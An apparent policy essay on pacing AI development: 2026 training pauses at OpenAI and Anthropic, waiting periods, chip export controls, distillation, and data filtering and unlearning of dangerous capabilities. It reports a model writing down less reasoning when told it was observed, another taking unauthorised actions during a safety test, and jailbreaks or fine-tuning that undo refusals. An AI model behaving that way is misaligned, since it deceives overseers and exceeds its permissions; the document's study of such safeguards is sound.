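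One reply to the objection is that developers learn by practice. A team will do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it did one of 10^27 the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and useful data, and they speed up research, so a company without them falls behind in ways that stored chips can't make up for. This reply has become stronger since AI began to do a large share of the research.

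Another reply is that a restriction need not end suddenly. A ceiling could do so if it expired, if a court struck it down, or if a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it. Legislators can avoid at least a sudden expiry by raising the ceiling gradually. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers gradually rising caps or taxes, with rates that can be adjusted, because nobody can predict when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops progress at a point where safety work achieves less, and may leave less time for the critical period.

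The objection is also weaker against measures that make chips more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, since these leave developers less to stockpile. The AI Futures Project worries about this problem mainly under long international agreements, when huge numbers of chips could sit unused like "dry tinder". It considers the problem less important for domestic measures, which could last a year or so at most.

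A reader of the AI Impacts post points out that idle chips also matter because they can be used to run copies of a model once it is trained. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train but needs only about eight to run. A developer that finished such a model after a pause could immediately run more than a thousand copies on the chips that trained it, and many more if it had kept buying chips during the pause.

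A short delay to a single company's training run should do little to postpone later milestones, and less than most other delays would. The company chooses when the delay ends, and in the meantime its researchers keep improving their methods and its suppliers keep delivering chips. The delay may still serve some other purpose well.

### OpenAI's halts in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's delays were emergency measures. Before the Hugging Face break-in became public, the company had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests did not cover. It restored limited access after building new tests and a system that monitors the model's whole sequence of actions.

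After the break-in OpenAI stopped much more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps:

- The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case.
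- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. The run had still not started when OpenAI published its account on August 18.
- It suspended many tasks that involved its upcoming model Astra, which it had decided on August 7 might be dangerously good at hacking. They could resume once engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and safety work moved first.

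The stated aim was to bring monitoring, alignment and security up to the standard the new models required. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI did not announce a pause in pretraining.

OpenAI says it used the time to build a new monitoring system, which is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alarms, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and should stop the activity if they can't. The system needs extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. If all of OpenAI's research compute carried that overhead, the square-root formula for research implies that progress would be about 9% slower, a loss of roughly a month every year. The actual slowdown is smaller because the system monitors only part of the work. Even so, this lasting safeguard could slow OpenAI more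 than the two-week pause did.

The pause did less to settle whether Astra was safe. OpenAI had wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing its largest run. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model anyway, which 80,000 Hours blames on competition. It notes that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

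Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies asked METR to review what had gone wrong. Such a review would not by itself establish which work they had stopped, or for how long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised decisions.

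### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic presented its next delay as a precaution. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says the main aims are to better protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) and to improve alignment. He adds that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

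Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Most of those already moved came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The company is also reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning environments, and it has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the improvements are not good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

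Smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, and had released its most powerful ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement. Separately, it has put further frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

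Amodei defends six weeks as "very substantial" because the top American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese rivals by more than six months to a year. By that standard, Anthropic risked a large part of its lead. But The Indian Express reported that he wants an extra year or two for safety work, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that, even if none of it is lost to catching up.

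### The waiting period before a model may help build the next

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try out a 14-day waiting period, starting when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this period, nobody at the company may use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for safety and security work once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

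Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer waiting period on every frontier developer, initially 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend it substantially. He is trying to separate acceptable uses of AI in AI development from unacceptable ones. Companies have for years used models to speed up arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data, which he considers harmless. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may soon be possible and no company should attempt. A waiting period would let AI keep helping with research but guarantee people time to examine each new model first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

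The waiting period also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. The AI Futures Project gave this as a reason for its older-model rule, which is similar but sets a wait of about nine months.

### Why two weeks can do more than six

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would delay two later milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, which requires AI that matches the best human researchers. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

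| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

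A calculation much cruder than Lifland's model shows how a 14-day delay can do more than a six-week one.

Suppose a new model would make a company's research 25% faster. During a 14-day waiting period the company carries on with its old model and gets 14 days of work done at the old pace. With the new model it could have done the same work in 11.2 days, so the wait has cost it 2.8 days. In general:

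delay per model = waiting period × (1 − old pace / new pace)

One waiting period thus delays the company by much less than its full length, but the next model brings another delay. Five models in a row, each speeding up research by 25% over the last, would make research about three times as fast, and their waiting periods would delay the company by 14 days in total. That is about Lifland's figure for the delay to full automation of AI research. More models come before the later milestone, and their waiting periods add to the delay.

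Anthropic's six-week delay happens once. By the same formula, going six weeks without a model that speeds up research by 25% sets the company back about eight days. The setback is smaller if the company keeps improving its existing models through reinforcement learning in the meantime, because the new model then offers a smaller advantage.

The delayed run is also a small example of the overhang objection. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, six weeks of research adds about 23% to the run's effective compute, and new chips add more. The model arrives later but is more capable than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

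If Lifland's figure of two to three days is right, continued research makes up for all but about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that it will not come close to making up for everything. Lifland thinks the model behind his figure slightly underestimates the delay. The two men may also be talking about different delays. The next AI model and any ability that only it will have could well arrive six weeks late, while later milestones hardly move.

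The formula also shows why a waiting period has more effect when progress is fast. Waiting for new models barely delays research if they hardly help with it, but if each one doubles the pace, a 14-day wait sets research back seven days every time. The AI Futures Project hopes that this will make such rules acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they should expect little delay.

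Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. For the 60- to 90-day period, he assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might improve its models in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. The 14-day figures depend on the rule staying in force until the milestones, but Anthropic has called the rule an experiment. If Anthropic alone waits, a rival could also reach the milestones first.

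Amodei wants a delay of at least a year, and even on generous assumptions, the legal waiting period would provide less than half of that. If the delay grows roughly in proportion to the waiting period, delaying the later milestone by a year would require a waiting period of six or seven months. Amodei would let the agency extend the period, and Lifland recommends a longer one from the start. He also values Anthropic's trial as practice, since a company that has tried the rule for two weeks will know more about how to follow it for three months.

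### Did the six weeks serve their own purpose?

The six-week delay succeeds if Anthropic starts the run with clearly better security and alignment than it would have had in November. Its estimated effect of two to three days on distant milestones does not make it a failure, because Amodei did not justify the delay by that effect.

Security is the more promising aim of the delay. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that does not exist yet, so engineers get the full six weeks to prepare, even if the delay barely slows research overall. They have specific tasks to finish, such as isolating clusters and replacing outside software with the company's own. UA.News reports that Anthropic has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That number is evidence of effort but only weak evidence of safety, because readers cannot tell from it how serious the flaws were or how many remain,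 and Anthropic would have fixed some of them without the delay.

Progress on alignment is harder to establish. Staff can remove a faulty training environment in an afternoon, but nobody will know whether the next model behaves better until it exists. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. thezvi criticises Amodei for assuming that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. These are strong objections to relying on short delays to control superintelligence, but weaker ones to a delay meant to correct known faults in how Anthropic trains its next model.

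### Whether anyone outside can check

Tech Trenches objects that the public has only Anthropic's word for the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, will not see the run begin, and have no say in whether the security work is good enough. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Freedom Bunker quotes a harsher critic, who thinks the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as moral restraint.

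The best evidence that Anthropic postponed something is its prospectus of October 26, which said the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that an employee would probably expose a faked delay after such a public announcement. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, which supports the security aim, but the evidence for the alignment aim is Amodei's later account. These sources don't show whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

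The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside than a start date, because an auditor would have to judge whether each of thousands of uses of a model counts as capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make that judgment if they could see what the model was doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could make such checks. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given them all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

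A law would give inspectors a right to that access, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators honest, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. It matters who enforces the proposed delay because, when the leading companies are only a few months apart, a regulator that wrongly held one of them back for 90 days could erase most of its lead.

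## Restricting some developers but not others

A company that a regulator holds back for 90 days loses its lead only because its rivals keep working. This is a case of displacement, the movement of restricted activity to another developer, country, method or time. The burst of training that can follow a pause is displacement in time. A rule that binds some developers and leaves others free is open to the other kinds as well. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, groups China's ways around American restrictions into closing the gap in computing power, industrial espionage and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. More generally, the main routes are these:

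| Route | What moves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on | The same research, at a company the rule doesn't cover | The rivals' money, chips and staff |
| Renting abroad | Training runs, to a data centre in a third country | Rules on who may rent |
| Smuggling | The chips themselves | Permits and customs checks |
| Distillation | Skills, from a strong model to a weaker one | Controls on access to the strong model |
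| Published methods | Ideas | Secrecy, and the time it takes to make an idea work |
| Open-weight models | Finished models that anyone can download | Almost nothing, once the weights are public |

Some of these routes are simple. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Ideas spread even more easily. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026).

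### The changing aims of American chip controls

American controls on chip sales to China are the best-documented test of a one-sided restriction. The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling the best AI chips to China, which it would normally refuse. Its official reason was that China used such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

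In 2023 US officials closed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell slightly slower chips designed for China, and in December 2024 they banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. By then, slowing China's AI had been a top priority in Washington for three years, according to The Wire China's *Chinese AI Companies Are Catching Up Despite U.S. Restrictions* (2024).

The second Trump administration added a commercial aim of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology by selling them some of it. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect Chinese chipmakers. On November 16 Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports.

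These aims conflict, because every chip sold to keep Chinese developers dependent also helps them catch up. None of the aims is to slow AI as a whole, and the controls probably don't slow it. American companies, which lead in AI, are short of chips, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another buyer, usually one of them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the gap from when an American model first reaches a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to when a Chinese model matches it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take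 to reach today's best score. It is longer than the backward-looking gap if they can't keep up their recent pace.

The seven-month average describes released models fairly well, but it may understate the American lead in technology. ChinaTalk adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The gap also changes sharply with each release. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the gap between the best American and Chinese scores fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It had grown to about nine by November 2025.

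Other measurements differ by several months. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka used one fixed index for the whole period and found open-weight models from all countries two to six months behind at release. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, equalled a Claude model that was 64 days old (HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026)). On a newer index with different tests, K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65.

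### Why the gap is not a year

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, ChinaTalk reports. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, the institute calculates that this advantage should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months.

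A rough calculation gives the same answer. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute then reaches each level of capability late by

lag = ln(16) / ln(12) ≈ 1.1 years

If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the lag would be about 10.5 months, so the same advantage in chips gives a shorter lead when efficiency rises faster. The calculation also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well.

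The institute attributes most of the difference between the expected 13 months and the observed gap to distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This lets it skip much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger model. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to having four times as many chips. The formula gives a similar figure, since a fourfold gain would cut the American advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold, which is worth a little under seven months.

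The distillation estimate is the least certain of these figures. The institute based it largely on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI found that the compute savings in these experiments ranged from several-fold on a science test to more than a hundredfold on an easier mathematics test. From this and other patchy evidence, it concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed across a broad range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. It also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and that developers still need to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

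The match between the predicted and observed gaps is only weak confirmation, since errors in opposite directions could cancel out. ChinaTalk argues that the total benefit of following is larger than 6.5 months. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training tasks for less, hear which methods work and perhaps steal secrets. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made genuine innovations. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic has reported had a very mixed effect. SCSP points out that benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because a skill raises the score equally whether a laboratory developed it or copied it.

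The scale of the copying is disputed too. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it counted more than 180 million messages to five companies over five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Both counts are Anthropic's own and unverified, and they don't measure how much the companies learned from what they collected. China has publicly rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

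### What happened when both routes narrowed

American rules long barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in other countries. Renting became their largest source of restricted computing power. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centres that rent to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed its releases because it lacks advanced chips.

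The spare capacity is good evidence that the new rules constrain Chinese customers, who would otherwise have used those chips. The delay at Zhipu is also evidence of an effect, but it involves only one company's release dates, and its cause is only alleged. Nobody yet knows whether the rules will delay any capability milestone for Chinese AI as a whole.

An earlier episode shows how hard such effects are to interpret. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This was a success against smuggling, but Chinese companies could still rent the servers that stayed in Malaysia. In 2026, Chinese firms also bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the US limits, to use for AI.

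Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data than before. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

A 90% cut may have less effect than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. It also estimates that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused in February, may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still more than enough for the R1 experiment, though a 99% cut would have left too few. Copying a stronger, broader model takes much more data, so the cut should matter more at the frontier.

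Distillation also shifts to channels that are harder to block. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, a practice that is hard to stop. Coding is especially exposed because when a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action, even if the reasoning is hidden, and check the results automatically. Chip controls help somewhat because, as IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes, distillation at scale still takes a lot of compute.

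Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months if these measures hold. Going by Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, so its developers did most of their work before the tightening. Its small lag is therefore not evidence against the new measures. The lag of Chinese models released in 2027 will be the test of whether the measures work.

### The case that the controls failed

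Critics had declared the controls a failure long before then. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said the controls had failed, though his company stood to lose sales because of them.

Critics of the controls make three claims. The first is that Chinese models are still only months behind after four years of restrictions. The second is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient, as with DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. The third is that the controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chips, and DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher adds that the shortage of chips and good data led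 some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude instead of building up their own methods. If so, the controls caused some of the displacement that made them less effective.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) replies that people expected the wrong thing from export controls. Controls can't easily stop a single training run, because it needs only a small share of a country's chips, but they raise costs across a whole industry. The paper also blames officials for taking months to act on known gaps. DeepSeek's V4 fits this account. DeepSeek admits it lacks the chips to offer the strongest version to most customers, and American officials assert that the company trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips (CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*).

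A shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently, but better methods come from experiments, and companies with more chips can run more experiments. Epoch AI points out that the transformer and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of compute. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers, so its discoveries don't close the gap with those companies by themselves.

Chinese chips are improving but remain far behind American ones. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's but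 is catching up. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. China could eventually defeat the controls by becoming self-sufficient, but probably not in the next two or three years.

It is harder to say how much of the American lead the controls created. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls. If the controls account for a fourfold difference in compute, and having less money accounts for the other fourfold, then the controls would have added six or seven months to the lead before accounting for distillation, and perhaps half that after. By this estimate, they delayed Chinese models by months, which matters for a policy meant to preserve a lead but is far from keeping China out of advanced AI.

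### If only American companies slowed down

A law that slowed American companies would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. Opponents of pacing expect China to continue at its present speed and take the lead. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

A large part of China's present speed in AI comes from following the leading developers. The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half of its Claude traffic to a new model within a day of the model's release. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he said that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly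 ever lead to surpassing Claude.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore separate what China produces from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through American models, chips and secrets. What matters for pacing is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. The AI Futures Project's figure of about a year for China to catch up with a halted United States starts from a present lead of four to eight months. It is a judgment, and the group gives no calculation for it.

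A simple model shows what the estimate implies. Let s be the share of full speed at which American companies work, and h the share of its present speed that China could keep up alone. If the rest of China's speed falls in proportion to America's, China moves at h + (1 − h)s, and closes a lead of L months in

time to catch up = L / (h × (1 − s))

For a lead of seven months and a complete halt, a catch-up time of 12 months means that h is about 0.58. In other words, China would lose about 40% of its speed. The same value gives these results for milder slowdowns:

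| Speed of American companies | Months to catch up if China doesn't slow | Months to catch up if h is 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 7 | 12 |
| A quarter of full speed | 9 | 16 |
| Half | 14 | 24 |
| Three-quarters | 28 | 48 |

At half speed, American companies do 12 months' work in 24 months, a delay of 12 months. The other rows in the last column show the same delay. A gentler slowdown can last longer, but it still gains about a year in total before China catches up, or seven months if China doesn't slow at all. A year is only the lower end of what Amodei wants, and it would use up the whole American lead.

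The model leaves out much that could change the answer. During a halt, Chinese companies could continue copying existing American models, so they might keep most of their speed until they came close to the frontier. If American companies needed fewer chips, more would be available for others to rent or smuggle unless export controls held. But China might also slow down for its own safety, and the United States could speed up again if China came too close, though restarting would take time.

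Delaying model releases hardly slows research, but it limits what followers can copy. ChinaTalk argues that if all American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to copy, and the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, and he supports first enlarging that lead through chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic has argued that closing the gaps in both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has an interest in these measures because they hold back its competitors.

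Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the British institute GovAI, doubts that such a lead would ever be used for a slowdown. People in Washington told her that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but when she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer. Their policies imply that a larger lead is always better. One way to extend it is to speed up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

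Qian thinks the fear of China is mainly psychological, because people treat any Chinese strength as a sign of imminent victory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. China has many gifted researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American ones in 2025. Raw data from Chinese surveillance is of little use for the specialized training that now drives progress. She argues that none of these advantages would let China leap ahead during a slowdown of a year or so.

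Her argument explains why Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead gives officials no point at which to stop, but it doesn't rule out defining a sufficient lead. If a government wants a year for safety work, it needs a lead that China would take at least a year to close, plus a margin for error. Legislators could write this minimum lead into a pacing law and relax the limits when the actual lead fell below it, much as the AI Futures Project suggests loosening American rules if China accelerates. They would first have to agree on how to measure the lead, and existing measurements differ by almost as many months as the lead itself.

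## Removing a dangerous capability from a model

Chip controls and pacing laws restrict AI as a whole, so they hold back a model's medical skill along with its knowledge of dangerous viruses. A developer can instead try to make a model unable to help with one dangerous task, such as building a biological weapon, and leave its other abilities intact. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, alter the model after training, confine the dangerous knowledge to parts of the network and then delete those parts, or train a new model on the outputs of an altered one.

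### Inability and refusal

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and users can sometimes get at it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. Anyone who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor them or take them back.

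No prompt can extract knowledge that a model lacks, but someone with the weights can try to add it by training the model further. Researchers therefore judge removal by its tamper resistance, meaning how much training it takes to bring the ability back.

Researchers test methods for removing dangerous capabilities on stand-ins for the real danger. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, published in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous work in fields such as biology and hacking. Other researchers try to remove medical knowledge, because even small models learn enough of it for a loss to show up.

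### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training documents in two stages. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a second program, which classified it based on its full text. More than 90% of documents skipped the second stage, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version had no second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text.

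The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the WMDP biology questions, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

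Those 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the text the models were trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Filtering should therefore stop casual tampering, but it offers much less assurance against a well-funded group with its own experts.

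Filters also flag documents they should keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it is meant to find, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are correct matches. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this loss of useful text by removing single words and phrases and keeping the rest of the document. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less compute to match the largest document-filtered model in medicine, and about 7,000 times less to match the largest token-filtered one. Both figures grew with model size.

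A model with no knowledge of a subject might fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. In Rathi and Radford's test, this happened only with document filtering, which left the model refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. After token filtering, the model learned to refuse medical questions twice as reliably as an unfiltered model.

Filtering has also worked on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins. They did worse on viral proteins but not on others, and the drop tended to be greater in larger models.

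It is not known whether this trend continues at the frontier. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through the filter could teach them more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unknown whether larger models will need ever more extensive filtering. Several leading developers say they filter their data, but as of August 2025 none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

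### Unlearning after training

Unlearning alters a finished model, which is far cheaper than training a new one. The best-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), appeared together with WMDP in 2024. It adjusts the model to reduce the sum of two penalties:

total penalty = misdirection penalty + preservation penalty

The misdirection penalty is high when the model reads dangerous text, unless the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, point in a random direction. The preservation penalty is high if the model's activations on harmless text differ from those of the original model. The altered model then processes dangerous text as noise and everything else much as before.

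Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning methods delete knowledge or hide it. They count a fact as deleted only if the mutual information between the fact and the model's weights is zero, which means nobody could learn anything about the fact by studying the weights. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should look no different from those it would have had if the year had been 1949.

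Researchers tested unlearning with facts chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and questioned it on the rest. Since the retraining hadn't taught the remaining facts, any that came back must still have been in the weights. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method that left the model's other skills largely intact.

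The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. On a four-option test where the model originally scored 70%, guessing alone would count as a 36% recovery. But 88% is far above that, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

Newer work confirms this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods are no more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly obscure what the model knows. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions to 26%, about the level of chance, but a small amount of retraining brought it back to 63%. With an added technique that makes relearning harder, accuracy after the same retraining was only 36%. This retraining was far smaller than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*,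 so it's unclear how long the protection would last.

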